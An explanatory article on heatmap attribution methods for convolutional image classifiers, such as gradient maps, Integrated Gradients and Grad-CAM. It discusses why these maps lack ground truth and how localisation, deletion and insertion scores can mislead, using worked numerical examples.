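# Can heatmap explanations of convolutional networks be scored, and do they show what a model relies on?

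## What is a heatmap explanation, and how is it computed?

A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on a picture that is meant to mark the parts that drove an image classifier's decision. The colours represent a grid of scores, also called a saliency map, in which a high score stands for a large contribution to the model's output. An attribution method is a procedure that computes this grid from a trained model, an image and a chosen class. Most of the common methods date from 2013 to 2017, when convolutional neural networks had become the usual tool for recognising images and nobody could tell from their millions of weights why a network had labelled a given photograph "fireboat". Researchers hoped to put these methods to practical use. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied its method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease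 from photographs of the retina, so that specialists could see which spots had counted towards the grade.

### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network receives a photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Its first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three, that slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies a filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid, called the filter's feature map. For example, a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives a sum of 3 where a black area (0) meets a white area (1) on its right, and 0 on an area of uniform brightness. This filter in effect detects one kind of vertical edge. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the network's answers are mostly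 right.

Each sum then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Later layers repeat these steps on the previous layer's feature maps, so their filters can respond to combinations of edges and eventually to parts of objects. Pooling layers shrink the maps, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

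In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a network they had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. It has 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in each of the next four. Its last layers are "fully connected", meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, and the units are no longer arranged in a grid. These layers produce one number for each of 1,000 classes, called the class score or logit. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Simonyan and colleagues used the score rather than the probability because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

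Most attribution methods use the gradient of the class score. For a single pixel, this is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes very slightly and all others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes it for every pixel at once, working back from the score through the layers and multiplying the rates of change. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes occlusion, the main alternative without gradients, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls.

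### Maps from the gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from a case in which importance is easy to define. Suppose the class score S were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but in the close neighbourhood of any one image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights in that approximation are the gradient at that image. So the plain gradient map is the gradient with its sign dropped, and the largest of the three colour values stands for the pixel:

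M(i, j) = max over colours of |∂S/∂x(i, j)|

Computing the map takes one backward pass and no retraining. Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. They separated the bright region from its background, drew a box round it and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With five guesses allowed per image, their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result, since their network had been trained without any boxes. The test was also an early example of judging a map by whether it highlights the object, a practice that persisted.

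A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which is a different quantity from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with money. Let the capital after ten years be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar belongs in the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then $105,000 of the final $115,000 came from the first and only $10,000 from the second. The ranking flips. To get the contributions, one multiplies each gradient by the value it applies to, and the result is the method known as gradient times input:

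Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is exactly right for a weighted sum, apart from the constant b, but only an approximation for a network. Black pixels usually have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that a black ball on a white background can therefore never be highlighted, even if the classifier correctly recognises it. The paper also questions some of the appeal of the method's crisp-looking maps, because a sharp edge in the photograph will produce a sharp edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

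Plain gradient maps, by contrast, look like static. Smilkov and colleagues had a guess about the cause. They took an image, moved it by an amount too small for a person to see, and followed the gradient for one pixel along the way. It swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Training rewards right answers and puts no pressure on gradients to vary smoothly, so much of the speckle might be local jitter without meaning. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages it out. Make n copies of the image, add random noise to each, compute a map for each copy and take the mean:

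SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Smilkov and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond about 50 noisy copies. They chose these settings by eye, reasoning that no ground truth existed for scoring the maps. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might accurately describe what the network was doing, in which case smoothing them away would make the map look better but less accurate. Colouring the map involves similar choices. A few pixels have gradients so much larger than the rest that the map may come out almost entirely black unless these values are capped. Smilkov and colleagues found a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient.

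Guided backpropagation gets its clean look by changing the backward pass itself. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which patterns excite units high up in a network, and they altered the rule for passing back through a ReLU. Take three units whose inputs on the way forward were 3, 2 and −1, and suppose the gradients arriving from above are 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the unit whose forward input was negative and passes on 0.4, −0.5 and 0. Zeiler and Fergus's "deconvolution" ignores the forward input and blocks negative gradients, which gives 0.4, 0 and 1.1. Guided backpropagation blocks on either ground: 0.4, 0, 0. As a formula for one unit with forward input z and incoming gradient g:

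outgoing value = g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

Repeating this at every layer removes everything that would have lowered the score, and often leaves a sharp line drawing of the animal in the photograph. But the result is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

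All the methods so far have trouble where small changes to the input don't change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation all give the input a score of zero, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a real network when a feature is so clearly present that slightly more or less of it doesn't change the output.

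Their remedy is to add up gradients over a whole journey. Choose a reference image x′ that stands for "nothing there", usually all black. Move in a straight line from x′ to the actual image x, collect the gradient at every point, average, and multiply by the distance each pixel has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the one-input example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from the reference to the input and 0 over the second half. The score is the average gradient, 0.5, times the distance, 2, which equals 1. For real images, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the exact value.

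The answer equals the full rise in the output because Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference.

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the small changes along a path must add up to the total change. If the output for the black image is close to zero, one can read the map as dividing the whole output among the pixels. Programmers can also use the sum to check their arithmetic. If the scores do not add up to the total change in output, they need more steps.

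Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), and both are 0 in the reference but 1 and 3 in the image. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire increase of 1 to the first input. Another method, from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over all orders, and attributes half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective". They argued that further axioms, including symmetry, single out Integrated Gradients, but later work found counterexamples to this claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods.

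The axioms don't determine which reference image to use, and the choice strongly affects the map. With a black reference, any pixel that is black in the photograph scores zero because its value doesn't change between the two images, as with the black ball. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) replaced the black image with random noise and averaged the maps over several draws. This approach ranked first among fifteen methods on seven of the paper's nine measures. The other methods included some that use large image generators to plot a curved path from the reference to the image.

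### Grad-CAM

The best-known heatmaps, which overlay blurry red and blue regions on a photograph, come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016) after noticing that guided backpropagation hardly responds to the choice of class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" look nearly the same. To get maps that differ between classes, they stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Feature maps in that layer respond to fairly complex things, such as parts of objects, and retain their rough locations, which are lost in the fully connected layers that follow.

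The method has three steps. First, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ in that layer. Second, average the gradient over all Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per map:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Third, multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell and cut off everything below zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

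A small example with two feature maps, each two by two cells, illustrates the calculation. Map 1 has a 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 0.5. Map 2 has a 2 in its bottom right cell and a weight of −1, so more activity in map 2 lowers the class score on average.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 1 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
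| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The heatmap has one bright cell. Its bottom right cell looks just like the two empty ones, although the network found something there that counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues cut the negative values because those probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the cut, the error in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. They therefore tested this part of the formula by how well the heatmaps agreed with boxes that people had drawn. The averaging in the second step also discards where in a map the gradient was large, which can make regions light up that the model does not use.

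If a network averages each final feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages as its class score, then before negative values are set to zero, the cells of the weighted map add up to that score, apart from a constant factor and any fixed offset. Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, works only on networks of this design. If there are further layers between the feature maps and the score, the weights are what Selvaraju and colleagues call a "partial linearization" of those layers.

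A Grad-CAM map is coarse because it is the same size as the feature maps. In VGG-16, a widely used network, repeated pooling reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 14 by 14 cells by the last convolutional layer. That leaves 196 scores for some 50,000 pixels, one for each tile of 16 by 16. To lay the grid over the photograph, software enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which gradually blends the values of neighbouring cells. The smooth outline of the cloud therefore comes from the enlargement rather than the network. The maps are least accurate for thin objects, and Selvaraju and colleagues show bicycles that their maps largely miss. For finer detail, they multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map of the same image and call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

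### The case for Grad-CAM in 2016

Selvaraju and colleagues claimed that their maps locate objects, are faithful to the model and help find bias in a dataset. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The Grad-CAM paper tested localisation by keeping the cells above 15% of a map's maximum, drawing a box round the largest connected patch and comparing it with ImageNet's annotations. With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's error was 56.5%, against 61.1% for the plain gradient and 57.2% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM was slightly ahead, at 45.1% to Grad-CAM's 46.4%. These figures count every misclassified image as an error. Among correctly classified images, the box was right in about 62% of cases for Grad-CAM and 64% for CAM, so Grad-CAM's narrow one-guess lead came from the better classifier, which CAM's design requirements would have ruled out. Grad-CAM's ability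 to work on an unmodified network is a real practical advantage. However, the localisation score measures overlap with a region that people marked, and a network can recognise a boat by the water around it.

Two other experiments tested what viewers take from these maps. In the first, 43 online workers looked at visualisations of photographs containing two kinds of object and named the one that the visualisation showed. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. In the second, another 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16, they rated its reliability at 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

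Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness, meaning how well a map matches what the model relies on, by comparing heatmaps with occlusion. Over 2,510 images, they correlated each heatmap's ranking of regions with a ranking by how much the network's score changed when they masked each region. The correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.168 for guided backpropagation and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods. The results on this test support that conclusion, but correlations of about 0.25 are weak. Occlusion is also an attribution method itself, and its maps change with the size of the masked patch, as Ancona and colleagues illustrate.

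A heatmap can look sensible without explaining the network's prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, which the researchers counted as robustness to adversarial noise. The maps may be accurate for those two class scores, since a class's probability can collapse just because another class's score has risen sharply, but they don't explain why the network predicted "airliner".

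The most persuasive example was a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each word from a popular image search engine. It did well on other images from the same source but less well on the test images, with 82% accuracy. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, and the network was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After retraining on a set of the same size with more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The heatmaps suggested a gender bias, and counting the images, reading the errors and retraining all supported this. However, none of those checks needs a heatmap, and this was a single case in which the stereotype was easy to guess.

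Other heatmaps are harder to interpret. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, Molnar runs several methods on VGG-16 with a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book. The network labels the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. The Grad-CAM map is not necessarily wrong, because the network might have used the book. All three maps follow correctly from their formulas, which measure different things. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and warn against reading a score as the effect of actually changing the feature. Whether a heatmap is correct and whether it shows reliance are therefore separate questions. It is correct if it highlights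 the regions that the network used, and it shows reliance if changing only the bright region would change the class score.

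## Why is there no answer key to score a heatmap against?

To measure a classifier's accuracy, researchers show it photographs that people have labelled and count how often its answer matches the label. Scoring a heatmap the same way would require labels that mark the regions of each photograph the network relied on, and nobody has these. A person can see that a photograph shows a greyhound, but can't tell from the photograph whether a network recognised the dog by its legs, its outline or the racetrack behind it. Researchers built heatmaps to find this out, and wouldn't need them if they already had the labels.

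Such labels would also be valid for only one network. "Greyhound" is the right label whichever network one tests, but two networks can both get it right by using different parts of the picture, and retraining a network can change which parts it uses. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) therefore call the ground truth for real photographs "fundamentally ill-defined". They make an exception for artificial images built so that only one part of the picture can predict the label.

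### Faithfulness and plausibility

Without an answer key, people tend to judge a heatmap by its plausibility, meaning whether it looks sensible. But a plausible map may not be faithful to the model. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a network that learns to detect tumours from X-rays, where every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. The network learns to look for the cross. A heatmap that highlights the cross is faithful, but a radiologist would probably call it a bad map. One that highlights the tumour would look much better but would hide the fault. Plausibility is therefore least reliable when a model has learned something wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

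Much research on explanation methods has nevertheless relied on impressions. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) cite a count of about 300 papers that proposed new methods. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in seven included a user study. A user study can show whether an explanation helps people with a task, but a study that asks people how good a map looks measures plausibility.

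### Pointing games and overlap

A more objective-looking substitute is to have people mark where the object is and measure how well the heatmap agrees. The simplest of these localisation scores is the pointing game. Take the brightest pixel of each heatmap and count a hit if it lies inside the marked region. The score is the share of hits:

pointing game score = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union (IoU) takes the whole shape into account. Choose a threshold, let H be the set of heatmap pixels above it and let G be the set of pixels that people marked. Then divide the area the two sets share by the area they cover together:

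IoU = |H ∩ G| / |H ∪ G|

IoU is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. Suppose a lesion measures 8 by 8 pixels and the heatmap highlights a 16-by-16 block that contains it. The IoU is 64/256, or 0.25, even though the pointing game may well count a hit. In VGG-16, a 16-by-16 block is a single Grad-CAM cell, so no map made of whole cells could do better on this lesion. A coarse grid alone can therefore cause a low IoU. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, use this limit to choose which layers of a network to compute a map from, because smaller targets need finer grids.

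A finer grid does not solve the main problem, which is that the network appears in neither formula. For a given photograph and a given set of boxes, the ideal map is the same for every network, including one that ignores the object completely. Rawal and colleagues argue that a score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes, and they find that evaluations on images often violate this principle. If a network relies on the background, a faithful map gets a low score. The X-ray example gives four combinations:

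| Network relies on | Heatmap highlights | Faithful? | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | Tumour | Yes | High |
| Tumour | Cross | No | Low |
| Cross | Cross | Yes | Low |
| Cross | Tumour | No | High |

A localisation score can't establish whether a heatmap is faithful, because an unfaithful map can score high and a faithful one can score low. To tell which case applies, we would need to already know what the network relies on. Localisation scores are still a good test for someone who wants to use a heatmap to find objects, as Simonyan and colleagues did in the ImageNet challenge.

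### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

Medical researchers often use localisation scores because doctors can mark where a disease is. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, collected mammograms of 2,992 women from three hospitals. Half of the women had pathology-confirmed breast cancer. They trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, to tell the two groups apart from two views of the same breast. Using the pathology reports and clinical notes, three breast radiologists drew boxes round the cancers by consensus.

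The network found 69% of the cancers among the 748 women held back for testing, and its overall accuracy was 80%. Cerekci and colleagues played the pointing game with Grad-CAM and two related methods, allowing a margin of 15 pixels on images 512 pixels wide. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Grad-CAM++ 0.30 and Eigen-CAM 0.35, so each method's brightest point missed the cancer in most images that contained one. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

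When the researchers counted only the cancers the network had found, the scores were almost unchanged, at 0.41, 0.31 and 0.36, so overlooked cancers do not explain the misses. The network was often right while the map pointed away from the tumour. Perhaps it had used other evidence, such as the general density of the breast, or perhaps it had used the tumour and the heatmap was wrong. The study cannot separate these possibilities, so its conclusion that the methods often fail to show how the model reached its decision goes further than the data. It does establish that a doctor should not use these maps from this network to locate a cancer.

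Eigen-CAM finds the dominant pattern in the last layer's feature maps and does not use the class score. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps of this kind barely change when they replace the weights of the network's final classifying part with random numbers. Such a map cannot explain why the network chose one class over another, yet Eigen-CAM did about as well as Grad-CAM in the mammogram study.

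Other studies report very different numbers. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps for 912 images had a mean IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a pointing game score of 0.91. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans and found that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The lung maps are much better at finding lesions, but it is unknown whether they also show more faithfully what the model relies on.

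In the lung study, three radiologists also read the scans without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Some of that improvement may come from seeing the same scans twice. Even if the heatmaps caused all of it, they could have helped by drawing attention to lesions, regardless of what the network had relied on.

Some papers use one localisation score to draw two conclusions. *ReViT-RF*, which presents a system for classifying and staging lung tumours, uses overlap with experts' outlines to assess the reliability of its Grad-CAM explanations and to check that the model relies on nodules rather than irrelevant structures. A single score cannot support both conclusions, because testing the heatmap requires already knowing that the network relies on the tumour, and testing the network requires already knowing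 that the heatmap is faithful.

### What does "important" mean?

Researchers can read every weight of a network and run it on any image they like, so in one sense nothing about it is hidden. They still have to decide what they mean by the regions it relies on. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that has two inputs and an output that cannot rise above 1:

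f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is also 1. This is like a photograph with two dogs, either of which would be enough to push the "dog" score to its maximum. How important is each?

The gradient is zero for both inputs because a + b is 2, well above the ceiling, so a small change to either leaves the output at 1. Removing one input also changes nothing, since f(0, 1) = f(1, 0) = 1. But removing both lowers the output to 0, so they cannot both be irrelevant. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together from a reference of zero. The gradient for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each scores 0.5. One could also start from zero and add only one input, which raises the output by 1.

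| Question | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? | 0 | 0 |
| How far does the output fall without this input? | 0 | 0 |
| What share of the rise from zero belongs to this input? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| How far does this input raise the output on its own? | 1 | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct. Shrikumar and colleagues treat the zeros as a failure of gradients and occlusion, and they are a failure if the goal is to divide up the credit. But if the goal is to learn whether the network would still output "dog" after one of the dogs was removed from the image, zero is the right answer and 0.5 is misleading.

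A single score per input also can't show that either input is sufficient. The function g(a, b) = (a + b)/2 also equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and Integrated Gradients again gives each input 0.5. But removing one input halves the output of g and leaves the output of f unchanged, so two functions with identical maps can respond differently to the same change. If reliance means how the output changes when a feature changes, then f relies on the pair of inputs without relying on either alone, and a heatmap can't show this because it only scores inputs individually.

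The scores also depend on the reference. If Integrated Gradients starts from a = 0 and b = 1 instead of from zero, the output is already 1 at the start and both scores are 0. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that define an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to follow from it, which nearby inputs to consider, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through the layers. The definition of absence alone can decide the result. Covering a dog's face with a grey patch may make the "dog" score collapse. Filling the gap to match the rest of the photograph will probably put another dog's face there, and the score may hardly change. Sarpong and Commey argue that until someone has fixed these choices, asking which of two explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed".

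A precise question, though, has a correct answer, and sometimes that answer is easy to compute. A plain gradient map, for example, is by definition a perfect answer to the first question in the table. Measuring the effect of blacking out each pixel separately in a 224 by 224 photograph would take 50,176 runs of the network, which is feasible. Testing every combination of pixels would take 2 to the power of 50,176 runs, far too many to carry out. So the answer key is missing partly because some precise questions take too much computation to answer, and partly because asking only "what mattered?" is too vague.

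### Indirect criteria

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) accept in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* that nobody can annotate what a network used, but they argue that researchers can still evaluate heatmaps. Their proposals and later ones mainly use three criteria: robustness, faithfulness and agreement between methods.

Agreement between methods is the easiest to check. The idea is that similar maps from several methods support one another, but the methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Rawal and colleagues give an example from a network that predicts diabetes from medical records. For one patient, Integrated Gradients counts body mass index as evidence for diabetes, while SHAP, another popular method,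 counts it as evidence against. Such a conflict is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because, as Zhang and colleagues concede, methods can share a fault. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, for example, share one in how they handle black pixels. In the two-dog example, the majority result from the gradient, removal and Integrated Gradients would be that neither dog matters.

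To test robustness, Zhang and colleagues cover part of the image and check whether the scores elsewhere stay the same. They acknowledge that covering a region destroys some context and can legitimately change the scores. For f = min(1, a + b), removing b has no effect while a is present, but takes the output from 1 to 0 once a is gone. Covering a should therefore change b's score from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. The test would penalise a map that showed this change correctly, even though it would pass a map that was the same for every image and network.

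Faithfulness tests come closest to measuring what a model relies on, because they involve the network itself. Most of them, including deletion and insertion scores, alter the regions that a heatmap ranks as important and measure how the output changes. They need no boxes, but Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues caution that the altered images are unlike any the network was trained on. Uninformative maps can also easily score well on some of these tests. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the heatmap, so the photograph disappears where the map is dark, and gives better scores to maps that keep the class probability high. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map with 0.5 at every pixel except two, which only fades the photograph. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its Average Drop was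 comparable to that of real attribution methods. The map did poorly on two other scores in the same experiment, so not every test of this kind has this flaw.

Zhang and colleagues instead chose a definition of importance to serve as the standard. They used the Shapley value, a method from economics, which averages a pixel's effect over all orders in which pixels can be added, and they filled absent pixels with the average colour. Computing it exactly for an image is infeasible, so they estimated it by sampling. To limit the computation, they compared only the average values for groups of pixels that a heatmap ranks highest or lowest, since much of the sampling error cancels out in those averages. This gives a usable answer key for one precise question, but a correct map of the effects of single removals would still be scored as wrong. In the two-dog example, the Shapley values are 0.5 and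 0.5, while the removal effects are 0 and 0.

Rawal and colleagues object to removal tests in general because the tests rest on the same assumption as many of the methods they are used to evaluate, that a feature matters if artificially changing it changes the output. An occlusion map, for example, has an advantage in a test that covers up patches. Their alternative, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features can predict the model's output, using real cases from the dataset instead of altered ones. They developed it for tables of data, where a column such as blood glucose means the same thing in every row. It does not transfer directly to heatmaps, because the pixel at a given position may show a dog's ear in one photograph and sky in the next.

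## What do deletion and insertion scores measure, and why do they disagree?

Deletion and insertion are the most popular scores for heatmap faithfulness. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced both in *RISE* so that researchers could test heatmaps without the human markings that localisation scores require.

### How to compute the scores

The deletion score measures how quickly the probability that a network gives a class falls as pixels are removed from a photograph, starting with those that have the highest heatmap values. The network is run on the original photograph, then again each time more pixels are replaced with a fixed value such as zero, until every pixel has been replaced. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. If the heatmap gives the highest values to the pixels that the network relies on, the probability falls early, so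 a smaller area is better.

An insertion score works in the opposite direction. Start with a version of the image in which every pixel has been replaced, and restore the original pixels, beginning with the top-ranked ones. The curve should now rise early, so a large area is good. If p₀, p₁, …, pₙ are the outputs from the first step to the last, the area under either curve is

area = (1/n) Σ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, summed over k = 1 to n

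This is roughly the average output as pixels are deleted or inserted, and some papers use the mean of all the recorded values instead. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, show that this choice can't change which pixel ranking scores best on a given image, because the two formulas differ only in how they count the first and last outputs, which are the same for every ranking. In one example, they ranked the pixels in a photograph of an albatross with Integrated Gradients and got a deletion score of 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the network completely stopped recognizing the bird.

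Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to test their own attribution method, also called RISE. It covers the photograph with thousands of random masks and gives each pixel the average probability over the masks that leave it visible. RISE beat Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, with a deletion score of 0.108 against 0.123 and an insertion score of 0.727 against 0.677, and it also beat Grad-CAM on VGG-16. But RISE computes its maps by dimming pixels to zero, and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero, which is the kind of shared assumption that Rawal and colleagues object to.

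Readers also have to check the order in which a paper removes pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a "deletion score" for which higher is better, because it removes the least relevant pixels first. The altered images therefore keep the top-ranked pixels, as in an insertion test, so the score is close to an insertion score computed in reverse.

### Three features and two replacement values

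The replacement value can decide which heatmap wins, even for a model as simple as a weighted sum:

f(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃

For the input (10, 2, 1), the output is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18. The gradient consists of the weights 1, 3 and 2, so it ranks x₂ first, then x₃, then x₁. Gradient times input gives 10, 6 and 2, so it ranks x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. The table shows the deletion test for both rankings, first with zeros as the replacement values and then with (9, 0, 0).

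| Replacement | Ranking | Outputs | Mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | Gradient times input | 18, 8, 2, 0 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 0) | Gradient | 18, 12, 10, 0 | 10 |
| (9, 0, 0) | Gradient times input | 18, 17, 11, 9 | 13.75 |
| (9, 0, 0) | Gradient | 18, 12, 10, 9 | 12.25 |

Gradient times input wins with zeros, and the gradient wins with (9, 0, 0), although the model, the input and both rankings are the same. If feature i has weight wᵢ and replacement value rᵢ, then removing it lowers the output by

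wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Replacing the features with zeros gives drops of 10, 6 and 2. Replacing them with (9, 0, 0) gives drops of 1, 6 and 2, because x₁ changes only from 10 to 9. Removing the features in order of these drops, largest first, always gives the lowest deletion score, and Hama and colleagues show that the same rule holds for any model that adds up separate effects of its features. Neither replacement is wrong. If x₁ is usually 9, a value of 10 is unremarkable and it makes sense for x₁ to rank last. Zero is the better choice if the aim is to find out what the model would do without any x₁ at all.

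For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients computes exactly these drops if its reference image is the same as the replacement, so it automatically gets the best deletion score. The match is not exact for a real network, but it could still give the method an unfair advantage. To avoid this, Kavak and Wachinger used the dataset's average colour as the replacement, because standard Integrated Gradients uses a black reference image.

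The insertion test gives the same winners as the deletion test in this example. With zeros as the replacement, the mean output is 11 for gradient times input and 8 for the gradient. With (9, 0, 0), it is 13.25 and 14.75. Restoring a feature raises the output by as much as removing it lowered it, so the deletion and insertion means add up to the same total for every ranking, 18 with zeros and 27 with (9, 0, 0). If both tests use the same replacement, they can disagree only when the features interact.

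### Dependence and sufficiency

Features do interact in real networks. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a lead. The network's "dog" probability is 0.6 if at least one dog is visible, plus 0.4 if the lead is visible. One heatmap ranks a dog first, then the lead, then the other dog. Another ranks the lead first, then the two dogs.

| Ranking | Deletion outputs | Mean (lower is better) | Insertion outputs | Mean (higher is better) |
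|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, lead, other dog | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.65 | 0, 0.6, 1, 1 | 0.65 |
| Lead, dog, other dog | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 | 0, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.60 |

The two scores favour different heatmaps, and both are right. The heatmap that ranks the lead first scores better on deletion because removing the lead lowers the probability by 0.4, while removing one dog changes nothing if the other is still there. The heatmap that ranks a dog first scores better on insertion because one dog on its own brings the probability to 0.6, while the lead on its own brings it only to 0.4.

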